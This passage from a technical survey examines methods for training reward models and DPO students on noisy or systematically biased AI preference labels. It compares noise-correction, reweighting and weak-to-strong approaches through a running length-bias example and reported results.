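The rows with no added flips are closer to the owner's problem, since UltraFeedback's labels contain an AI's mistakes. FA-DPO gained about 5 points of accuracy there over plain DPO, but the win rate stayed at 67%. The accuracy gain is also hard to interpret because the test labels come from the same AI as the training labels, so a model that copied that AI's biases more closely would score higher too.

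FA-DPO's features have the same values if the two responses swap places, so the rate can depend on how large the length gap is, but not on whether the label went to the longer answer. FA-DPO can learn that a labeler is unreliable when the lengths differ greatly. In World B, it cannot assign a rate of 1 to the 200 mislabeled pairs and 0 to the rest unless the mislabeled pairs also differ from the others in one of its features. The loss also provides no incentive to do so, because a student that prefers longer answers and sets every rate to 0 already fits World B's labels perfectly.

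### Fitting the rates to a small clean set

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use checked labels to settle the ambiguity. Their method works on single responses, each with a label of 1 for good or 0 for bad, and gives each response two error rates. μ(x) is the chance that a good response gets the label "bad", and ν(x) is the chance that a bad one gets the label "good". Given a large noisy set and a small clean set:

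1. A small network reads each noisy response and estimates μ(x) and ν(x).
2. The method converts each noisy label r into a recovered label, (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)).
3. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the noisy responses, with their recovered labels, to the clean ones. A match is cheap when the texts are similar and the labels agree.
4. The network adjusts its rates to lower the total cost, and steps 1–3 repeat.
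5. A reward model then trains on all the noisy responses with the unbiased loss, using the two estimated rates for each.

When both error rates are 0.2, step 2 turns a label of 1 into 1.33 and a label of 0 into −0.33. If 80% of the labels for good responses are right, the recovered labels for those responses average exactly 1. CleanRM matches labels to ones that people have checked, whereas SelectiveRM matches them to the reward model's own predictions.

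The method matches the text as well as the label. If it compared only the overall shares of good and bad labels, it could make those shares agree by changing labels on the wrong responses.

Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into good and bad labels, which they treated as true. They kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped labels in the rest, using the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels to set each response's flip probability.

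The table gives R² on clean test data. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average label scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0. MW-Net, which learns a weight for each example, and TrainRef, the strongest competitor, both use the clean set. NDX corrects the loss with error rates that depend on content but uses no clean labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
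|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| NDX | 0.258 | 0.443 | 0.757 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| MW-Net | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
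| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of CleanRM's gain comes from estimating a separate error rate for each pair. Replacing these rates with one global rate lowers R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. Keeping the separate rates but switching to forward correction lowers it to 0.232, which is surprising because forward correction usually did better than the unbiased loss in experiments with a single rate.

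A clean set doesn't guarantee an advantage, and how a method uses its clean labels evidently matters more than having them. On HelpSteer, the eight competing methods with a clean set have an average R² of 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the twelve without one. On the other two datasets, the clean set helps slightly.

CleanRM also has the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but not the lowest mean absolute error on any of them. On HelpSteer, its mean absolute error is 0.163, against 0.076 for NDX. None of these metrics directly measures how often the reward model orders two responses correctly, which is what someone with preference pairs would most want to know.

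Language models trained on the rewards did improve. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

HelpSteer has about 37,000 labeled responses, so a 5% clean set contains roughly 1,800 checked labels, nine times the owner's 200. Pan and colleagues found that a fifth of the clean set still gave an R² above 0.47 on UltraFeedback with 20% noise. That is encouraging, but the errors were again simulated. A reward model's predictions determined them, so they may be unusually easy for another network to predict from the same text.

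The algorithm also departs from the theory, because the proof that the method finds the right rates uses average labels, while the transport step compares individual ones. Suppose a group of similar responses are all good but 20% are labeled "bad", so that μ = 0.2 and ν = 0. The recovered labels are 1.25 for "good" and 0 for "bad", which average to the clean label of 1. But if the transport step compares labels by squared error, the recovered labels have a mean squared error of 0.25, and the uncorrected labels only 0.20. The matching would then favor rates of zero over the true ones. The proof also assumes that both good and bad responses exist close to every point, which is doubtful wherever the content makes quality obvious.

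CleanRM doesn't yet handle preference pairs, and Pan and colleagues leave that extension to future work. An owner could adapt the unbiased loss to pairs easily enough, but would have to test the error-rate estimates separately.

### When the two rates add up to one or more

CleanRM's guarantee requires μ(x) + ν(x) < 1 for every response. Menon and colleagues make the same assumption and explain that if the rates sum to exactly 1, a response has the same chance of being labeled "good" whether it is good or bad, so the label gives no information about quality. If the two rates are equal, each must be below one half.

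The condition must hold for every input separately, so an audit that finds an average error rate of 20% does not establish it. On World B's 200 mislabeled pairs, the error rate is 1. If the same rate applies in both directions, the two rates sum to 2, which is far more than the theorem allows.

Yet the formula would still work if the owner knew the rates. With ε = 1, the unbiased loss is

[(1 − 1)ℓ(m) − 1 × ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2) = ℓ(−m),

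which is the plain loss on the reversed label. With ε = 0 it is the plain loss on the label as given. The correction would therefore flip the 200 wrong labels and leave the 800 right ones alone. The algebra breaks down only at a rate of exactly one half.

The owner can't know these rates without knowing which answer is better in every pair, which would make the labels unnecessary. For example, if we use two rates and record each verdict as "longer" or "shorter", the audit would give error rates of 0 and 1 for World B. These sum to 1 on every pair, so the two-rate formula divides by zero.

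The owner can partly solve the problem if the errors cluster in a group that can be recognized without knowing the right answers. Suppose 250 of World B's pairs concern simple factual questions, and the shorter answer is better in 180 of them but in only 20 of the other 750. The labeler's error rate is then 72% on factual questions and 2.7% elsewhere. A trusted sample of 200 would contain about 50 factual pairs with about 36 errors, enough to show that the error rate on factual questions is above one half.

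With these two rates, forward correction would train the student to prefer shorter answers to factual questions and longer answers elsewhere. That student would order 910 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, up from 800. The remaining 90 pairs do not follow their group's pattern, and the group rates cannot be used to identify them. If the errors did not cluster in any recognizable way, the best estimate would be a single rate of 20% for every pair.

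### The case for ignoring the noise

Because these rates are so hard to estimate, it might be better to skip the correction. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove that plain training is close to optimal in one sense. If the two error rates sum to at most ρ on every input, the trained classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. For any method that uses only noisy labels, there are problems on which this excess is at least ρ/16.

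The lower bound uses an example much like Worlds B and C. With ρ = 0.4, the true label of some input is "positive" 62.5% of the time in one world and 37.5% in the other. Flipping 20% of the positive labels in the first world, and 20% of the negative ones in the second, makes the noisy labels split 50–50 in both, so the two worlds are indistinguishable however much data is collected. Adding inputs whose true label is certain doesn't help, because their error rates may differ from this input's.

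"Optimal" is a loose term here, since the upper bound of 3ρ is 48 times the lower bound of ρ/16. At ρ = 0.4 the upper bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, obtain much tighter bounds by measuring how much of the true signal survives in the labels. Let q(x) be the probability that the longer answer is truly better and q̃(x) the probability that the label picks it. The surviving signal is

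(q̃(x) − 0.5) / (q(x) − 0.5),

or 0 if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half. In World A it is 0.6 on every pair. In World B it is 1 on the 800 correctly labeled pairs and 0 on the other 200.

Suppose the signal is above κ on all but a share s of the pairs. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, plain training then has an extra error of at most

s + (1/κ)√(V/n),

where V measures the complexity of the classifier and n is the number of examples. In World A, s is 0 for any κ below 0.6, so a plain student eventually orders every pair correctly. In World B, s is 0.2, the error rate of a student that follows length. No method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an extra error below s/2 on all problems of this kind, or 10% for World B's share. Reaching 10% would mean guessing at random on the 200 bad pairs, and the owner would first have to know which ones they are.

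These results assume that the learner has only noisy labels and no trusted sample. They also assume that the classifier can represent the best prediction of the noisy labels, yet is simple enough that V is small compared with n. A large network that can memorize its training data does not meet that last condition. The bounds concern the worst case, so a method can do better if it makes an extra assumption that happens to be true.

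Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend extracting features with a pretrained model and fitting a simple classifier to them without noise correction. On CIFAR-10 images with human labels that were wrong 40% of the time, a linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly below the 96.3% of a specialized noisy-label method. On the 100-class version, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best competing method. The pretrained features probably account for much of that lead. Zhu and colleagues also estimate that the most likely noisy label was wrong for no more than about 4% of the CIFAR-10 images, so those labels were closer to World A than to World B despite their high error rate.

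For a reward model, the equivalent would be a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. This may help against isolated errors, but the language model's features almost certainly encode length, so the layer could still learn World B's rule.

Uncorrected training performed worst on all three of Pan and colleagues' datasets, but this does not necessarily contradict the advice. They trained a three-layer network for up to 600 passes, with early stopping, and R² measures the size of predictions as well as their order. If 20% of labels are wrong, a student trained without correction should give a clearly good response a probability of 0.8, which lowers R² but keeps the response above one half. Menon and colleagues prove that when the error rate varies with content, one half is the only cutoff that stays valid; at any other, the owner needs to know the rate. Ignoring the noise is therefore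 safer for picking the better of two answers than for training a policy on the size of the reward.

A single error rate remains a popular compromise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls one rate per class the standard assumption and says it works in practice even where the noise may vary between examples. That is plausible when the labeler is right more often than wrong on every kind of pair. When the labeler is wrong at least half the time on some kind of pair, Im and Grigas conclude that the learner needs clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. Even the owner's 200 checked pairs are enough to show that the noise in World B can't be ignored, since a plain student trained there would get all 40 of the known errors wrong.

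## Reweighting pairs by how reliable they look

Selection gives each pair a weight of 1 or 0. Reweighting also allows weights in between, so a doubtful pair can still contribute to training. The weight can come from the student's own confidence, agreement among several labelers, a trusted sample, or a bias the owner named in advance. If every labeler shares World B's length bias and the owner hasn't thought of length, only the trusted sample can expose the errors.

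### Weights from the student's confidence

The simplest weights fall as a pair's loss rises, which makes them a soft form of small-loss selection. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is a more careful version that can also reverse a label. It gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and applies the same forward correction as FA-DPO, with an error rate of 1 − w, so a weight below one half starts to reverse the label. FA-DPO predicts the error rate from a few features, but RW-DPO fits each weight separately. One free weight per pair could explain away any label, so RW-DPO adds a penalty that is zero at w = 1 and grows as w falls, up to a fixed maximum. Training has four steps:

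1. Train the model with plain DPO.
2. Take the gap between the scores of each pair's labeled winner and loser, and divide it by an estimate of the gaps' standard deviation that a few extreme values can't distort.
3. Keep w = 1 for each pair whose label the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly, and lower w for the others.
4. Continue training with the new weights, then return to step 2.

In Luo and colleagues' language-model runs, a label kept its full weight unless the model contradicted it by more than 0.85 standard deviations. By their formula, the first-round weight is 0.91 for a label the model contradicts by one standard deviation, 0.66 for two and 0.60 for three. With these settings the weights never fall below one half, so the method lowers the weight of suspicious labels but doesn't reverse them.

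That caution is sensible, because one label is weak evidence of whether someone flipped it. Luo and colleagues prove that, if the prior probability of a flip is 50%, even a person who knew a pair's true gap d would misjudge whether its label was flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|). This minimum is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among n pairs requires gaps of about log n, or 6.9 for 1,000 pairs, and people almost never disagree about pairs with gaps that large.

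The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. RW-DPO lowered the weight of 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others. At those rates, it would lower the weight of about 60 of the 200 wrongly labeled pairs in World A and about 96 of the 800 correctly labeled ones, so most of the pairs it down-weighted would have correct labels.

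The models trained with RW-DPO did well anyway. Against a model trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels, RW-DPO's win rate stayed at 53–55% as the flip rate rose, while plain DPO's fell from 46% to 35%. But finding the flips may not be the main reason, because a competing method, PLC-DPO, spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs and had almost the same average win rate (54.0% against 54.1%). Both methods also beat plain DPO when the researchers flipped nothing. RW-DPO needed a second pass through the data to do this well, whereas reward models often train for only one.

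Simulations with a linear model show more clearly which errors RW-DPO can handle. The table gives the angle between the learned and true preference directions, so lower is better.

| Which labels the researchers flipped | Plain DPO | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Pairs that share an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| Only pairs with a clear winner | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

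RW-DPO recovers most of the loss when the errors contradict clear preferences. It recovers very little when the errors follow a feature, which is the case closest to World B. Luo and colleagues explain that such errors can teach the first DPO model the wrong preferences even when they are a minority, and that RW-DPO then stays near that model. In World B, a first model that has learned to prefer length agrees with all 1,000 labels, so every weight stays at 1.

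### Weights from agreement among labelers

If several labelers judged the data, the owner can give more weight to the reliable ones without knowing in advance who they are. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with expectation-maximization, a standard way to estimate hidden quantities by alternating between two steps. Each labeler has a reliability η, the probability that one of its labels is right.

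1. **Expectation.** Estimate the probability w that each label is right. If the student gives the labeled winner a probability p, then w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. **Maximization.** Train the student with weight w on the given label and 1 − w on the reversed one. Then set each labeler's reliability to the average w of its labels, and return to step 1.

For a labeler with η = 0.9, w stays at 0.9 if the student gives the label a 50% probability of being wrong. If the student raises that probability to 90%, w falls to 0.5. The label and its reverse then count equally, so training pulls the student's probability back toward 0.5.

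Suppose labelers 1, 2 and 3 each judge all 1,000 pairs in the running example and get 80%, 80% and 90% of them right. In one case, all their errors are random and independent. In the other, labelers 1 and 2 always pick the longer answer, as in World B, and only labeler 3's errors are random. Each labeler's estimated reliability starts at 0.9, and the student starts undecided but can learn to tell which answers are better.

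| Labeler | True accuracy | Final reliability, independent errors | Final reliability, labelers 1 and 2 follow length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.74 |

When the labelers' errors are independent, the estimates are too high because the student attributes some of the disagreement to close calls. But the estimates still rank the labelers correctly, and the student learns to order every pair correctly.

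When labelers share a bias, the method treats agreement as accuracy. On the 200 pairs where the shorter answer is better, 70% of all labels pick the longer one, so after one round the student gives the longer answer a probability of 0.66. In the next round, labelers 1 and 2 rise to 0.98 and labeler 3 only to 0.92, and the gap keeps widening. By the end, the student prefers the longer answer in every pair. Labeler 3 picked the shorter answer 260 times and was right 180 times, but all 260 labels now have a weight of 0, so the student trains on their reverse.

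Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the student's probabilities already match true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In a controlled test with one or two simulated labelers, their estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, but the added errors were artificial noise, not a bias that the labelers shared.

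Real AI labelers do share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against the usual assumption that labelers are independent, because they share pretraining data, model families and later training. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), seven judges from seven different model families carried about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. The paper also tested Dawid–Skene, the 1979 method that RE-PO builds on, and it beat a simple majority vote on only one of four datasets. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. Choosing labelers from different developers may not help much, since in each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different families.

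*CARE* (2026) tries to account for this by modeling hidden factors, such as verbosity, that sway all the judges at once. That is better than assuming the judges are independent. But if every labeler always picks the longer answer, their labels can't show whether the shared factor is a bias or a true preference, which is the difference between World B and World C.

An owner with only one AI labeler can't measure agreement between labelers, so RE-PO estimates a single reliability for the whole dataset. The weights then vary only with the student's confidence. Cao and colleagues used this version in their main experiments. It raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare responses to a set of prompts. Most of that gain depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. At 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, the win rate was only about 31%.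 With 227 human annotators, RE-PO could estimate separate reliabilities, and it beat plain DPO by 3 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama 3 8B.

### Weights learned from a trusted sample

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that a high loss can mean either a wrong label or a rare example. Methods for noisy labels therefore give high-loss examples less weight, while methods for unbalanced data give them more. Ren and colleagues instead choose the weights that most reduce the loss on a small clean set. World A has both noisy labels and unbalanced data, since the correct labels for the shorter answer are rare.

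Let fᵢ(θ) be the loss on training pair i for a student with parameters θ, and let F(θ) be the average loss on the trusted sample. If pair i has weight wᵢ, one training step of size α changes the parameters to

θ′ = θ − α Σᵢ wᵢ∇fᵢ(θ).

The chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the trusted loss, starting from weights of zero:

∂F(θ′)/∂wᵢ = −α ∇F(θ) · ∇fᵢ(θ).

Training on a pair therefore lowers the trusted loss if the pair's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the trusted gradient. The method makes each weight proportional to the dot product ∇F · ∇fᵢ, sets negative weights to zero, and scales the weights in each batch to sum to one. It repeats this at every step, which makes training take about three times as long.

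To apply the rule to the running example, suppose the student scores answers on two features, length and quality, where quality means everything else that makes an answer good. The two answers in a pair differ by one unit on each feature, and the student starts with no preference. In Worlds A and B, the trusted sample pushes the student toward quality with a strength of 0.5. It pushes toward length with a strength of 0.3, because the longer answer wins 80% of the time. In World C the longer answer always wins, so the strengths are 0.3 for quality and 0.5 for length. Each training label pushes with a strength of 0.5 on both features, toward whatever its winner has more of. The table gives the resulting products.

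| Answer with higher quality | Label picks | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Longer | Shorter | −0.4 | no such labels | no such labels |
| Shorter | Shorter | 0.1 | no such labels | no such labels |
| Shorter | Longer | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In World B, the 200 wrong labels have a negative product, so they get zero weight. In World C, the same 200 labels are right and keep a positive weight. The rule also removes every wrong label in World A, but right labels for the shorter answer get only a quarter of the weight of right labels for the longer answer.

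The weights separate wrong labels from right ones less well at first if quality is harder for the student to detect than length. If the quality feature is half as strong, World B's wrong labels start with about 41% of the weight of the right ones. They lose that weight once a student that has learned only length gives the longer answer a probability of 80%. At that point the trusted sample stops pushing the student toward length, and the products for the wrong labels turn negative.

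Even then, the longer answer is labeled the winner in every training pair that still has weight, so the data remain as confounded as they would be after perfect filtering. Ren and colleagues add the clean examples to the training set, which helps here because the shorter answer wins in 40 of the owner's trusted pairs.

Their experiments also show that the clean set is most useful when label errors have a pattern. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped uniformly, the gradient rule reached 86.9% accuracy using 1,000 clean images, and random weights reached 86.1% using none. When 40% of the labels in every class were changed to one particular class, the gradient rule reached 86.7% with ten clean images per class, while random weights reached only 69.5%. Ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the same clean images, reached 85.2%, so simpler methods may provide much of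 the clean set's benefit.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) ran a related experiment on language data, flipping some labels to simulate a length bias. It then estimated how much each training pair changed a reward model's loss on a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. These estimates detected the biased labels better than every baseline.

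Using only short winners makes the bias much easier to see. In the running example, a trusted sample with only the 40 shorter winners would give World B's wrong labels a product of −0.5 and the right labels a product of 0. Such a sample is therefore good for finding suspicious labels but poor for setting training weights.

### Why a function of the loss is not enough

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) also learns weights from a clean set, but it computes each weight from the pair's loss, using a small network called MW-Net with one hidden layer of 100 units and an output between 0 and 1. At each step, the method makes a trial update of the student, adjusts MW-Net to lower the student's loss on the clean set after that update, and then updates the student with the new weights. This avoids choosing a weighting curve by hand, and the weights vary less from step to step than under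 Ren and colleagues' rule.

However, two pairs with the same loss always get the same weight. At the start of training in World B, all 1,000 pairs have a loss of 0.69. The products in the table average 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so MW-Net raises the weight of every pair, including the wrong ones. If the student later scores the longer answer 3 points higher in every pair, every pair has a loss of 0.05. The trusted sample then shows that the student is wrong on 40 pairs, but MW-Net can't single out the 200 wrong training labels, because they have the same loss as the correct ones. It could lower all the weights together, which would slow training without changing what the student learns.

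The same weakness appears with images. *CMW-Net* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested label errors that replace a class with a similar one, which made the losses of right and wrong labels overlap. With 60% noise on CIFAR-10, MW-Net reached 68.6% accuracy, slightly below the 69.7% of unweighted training, while Ren and colleagues' rule reached 88.2%. The clean set consisted of low-loss training examples whose labels had not been checked, so it gave neither method better information.

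CMW-Net adds the size of each class as a second input and raises accuracy to 91.3%. For preference pairs, the owner could treat "label picks longer" and "label picks shorter" as the two classes, but World B has only one of them. The weighting function would need an input that separates wrong labels from right ones, such as the prompt's topic or features from the text.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a separate weight for each possible label on each pair. Suppose 70% of the labels on some kind of pair pick the longer answer, but people are evenly split. Giving each of those labels 43% of the weight of a label for the shorter answer brings the student back to a gap of zero. The paper proves that ideal weights of this kind give the same result as training on clean labels. But World B has no labels for the shorter answer,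 so no set of positive weights can make the student prefer it.

### Weights against a named bias

An owner who already suspects a particular bias can choose weights that account for it. Noise-robust DPO (nrDPO), a method from 2025, weights each pair by the product of three factors. The first is larger when a frozen reference model strongly prefers one of the two responses. The second is smaller when that preference changes after the method removes the earlier part of the prompt. The third targets verbosity and is smaller when the responses differ greatly in length.

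The length factor depends on the size of the length difference, not on which response won. In World B it would reduce the influence of pairs with large length gaps, but every label would still favor the longer answer. It would do the same in World C, where those labels are right. Because the factor assumes a length bias rather than detecting one, the owner still has to check for the bias with a trusted sample.

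One test of nrDPO used AI labels with an unusually high error rate. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, relabeled up to 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data. The new labels reversed 52–54% of the human ones, slightly more than the 50% expected from random labels. By comparison, Lee and colleagues' labeler matched human labels on 72% of harmlessness pairs. One possible reason for the gap is that the Llama labels came from comparing how probable each response was, and a harmful response can be quite probable.

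With 5,000 labels from the smaller model, plain DPO ordered 49.4% of human-labeled test pairs correctly, and nrDPO's weights raised this only to 50.3%. A stricter version reached 60.1% by also dropping every pair whose label contradicted the reference model. Fine-tuned models similar to that reference ordered about 56% of test pairs correctly by themselves. If the reference model's mistakes were unrelated to the labeler's, dropping the contradictions would raise the share of correct labels only from 47% to about 53%, so much of the improvement probably comes from the reference model's own preferences. On 10,000 human labels, which had fewer errors to correct, the same filter lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%.

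Whether labels this wrong are still useful depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors were random, reversing every label would make 53% of them right, and by Chowdhury and colleagues' measure it would take about 230 such labels to match one clean one. But the same average accuracy could come from a labeler that is right on 90% of one half of the prompts and 3% of the other half. Those labels would be very informative, because the owner could keep the first half and reverse the second. When the reversal rate is near one half, the owner should split a trusted sample by topic to see which case applies before trying any weights.

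## When the labeler's errors follow a pattern

Two labelers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. In the running example this is true by construction, because length is one of the features the student can use. Researchers have tested whether real networks behave the same way by holding label accuracy fixed and changing only which labels are wrong.

### Performance gap recovered

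Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models label training data for larger ones, all from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger student on the results. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

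PGR = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − labeler's accuracy).

If the labeler is right 80% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 85%, the PGR is 0.5. In World B, a student that copies the length rule has a PGR of 0, and one that learns quality has a PGR of 1.

On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. The PGR was much lower on the preference comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. If the labeler is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student with a PGR of 0.1 is 81% accurate.

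### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues ran the cleanest test, using linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions. They gave the labeler only some of one language model's internal features and gave the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the labeler's labels exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the labeler. On test questions, it agreed with the labeler more often than the labeler was right, which is possible only if it copied some of the errors.

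The researchers then corrected these labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the labeler's accuracy. This time the student became far more accurate than its labels.

In a third version, the student trained on verdicts from a labeler with 300 features, after some of the verdicts had been flipped at random. The student reached about the accuracy the labeler had before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. An AI labeler probably makes both kinds. If it errs on 20% of pairs and half of those errors follow a rule the student can learn, the student should end up at roughly 90% accuracy.

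Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on labels with different kinds of errors. They took correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model had got wrong, either at random or on the longest inputs, the shortest inputs, or the examples on which the ceiling model was most or least sure. The students' accuracy varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. Students trained on random flips often improved throughout training. Those trained on a weak model's real errors often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes, and those trained on flips of the longest inputs began copying much sooner.

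That last condition resembles World B in that both follow rules that are easy for a network to learn, which is probably what matters. The rules do differ, since the flips fell on examples with long inputs, whereas World B's labeler compares the lengths of two answers.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the weak model's label. The student could copy the labeler by reading one word, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. World B is close to this case, because comparing the answers' lengths is enough to know the label.

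Random errors can also do harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on HH data with randomly swapped labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model, DeBERTa, stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. But the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels no longer carried any information. A reward model that can't learn much from its labels may rely on length instead, even if the labeler has no length bias.

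### How fast a student copies mistakes

Training for only one pass protects a student much less against systematic errors than against isolated ones, because the student can learn the pattern from some pairs and apply it to pairs it has never seen. On the ChatGPT preference data, when the student was much larger than the labeler, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass.

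Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on the preference data. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, since finding the best point requires correct labels. An owner with 200 trusted pairs could use those pairs to choose the stopping point, but if the labeler is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR gain of 0.05 is only half a percentage point of accuracy, which is too small to detect with 200 pairs. A student in World B that learned quality first and length later would lose 20 percentage points, which the owner would easily notice.

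Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that their students may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes. A student would not need special features to copy a length bias.

### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that reinforces the student's own predictions:

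loss = (1 − α) × (log loss on the given label) + α × (log loss on the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1).

This is the same as training on a mixture of the label and the student's current preference. Suppose the label favors the longer answer and the student favors the shorter one. With α = 0.5, the mixture gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and pulls the gap toward zero. With α = 0.75, it gives the shorter answer a probability of 0.75, so the student keeps a gap of 1.10 in that answer's favor. If the student and the label favor the same answer, the mixture equals the label.

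Over the first 20% of training, the researchers raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive. This rule suits shuffled preference pairs, since the better answer comes first about half the time.

With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. When the prompt contained the weak label, the PGR was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. A different method worked best for reward modeling, in which the student first trained on the text of the preference data without the preference labels.

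The effect of the confidence loss depends on what the student has learned by the time α is large. In World B, the loss can preserve a learned preference for quality, but if the student has learned to prefer length, the loss reinforces that preference.

More conventional noisy-label methods did little in Burns and colleagues' tests. A noise-robust loss was no better than the ordinary one. Training only on the 5–20% of labels the weak model was most confident in helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70–80%. Lee and colleagues' AI labelers had accuracies in or near that range.

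### What later work has changed

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds the same rise and fall in a simple theoretical model, where a linear network labels data for a two-layer student network. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can then make it worse. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still generally fall short of those trained on correct ones.

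However, preference data now looks less hopeless than it did in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to label chat preferences for a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates error rates for each example from its features, as FA-DPO does. It also uses information that FA-DPO lacks, namely the larger model's preferences before any training on the labels, measured with several prompts and both answer orders. If the larger model already recognizes quality, these preferences could reveal World B's errors, although in World C they would cast doubt on correct labels.

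Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels are easiest to predict from the larger model's internal features and agree most with the labels of neighboring examples. The method evidently works on a small model's mistakes, but it would fail in World B for the same reason as SelectiveRM.

Unlike the owner, the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which Wen and colleagues computed from correct labels. When the researchers tried the FA-DPO-like method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production preference data, it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's weak preferences when it had to answer "A" or "B" immediately.

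### When a student corrects its labeler

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain why a student might improve on its labeler. The student corrects the labeler's mistake when it cannot fit that mistake without making additional errors elsewhere.

Their example is a labeler that marks a film review as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that counts words can put all its weight on those two words, fit every label and copy every mistake. Copying the mistakes is harder for a student that works from a summary of the review's meaning. A negative review that uses "incredible" sarcastically resembles other negative reviews in meaning, so fitting its wrong label would mean misclassifying some of them too.

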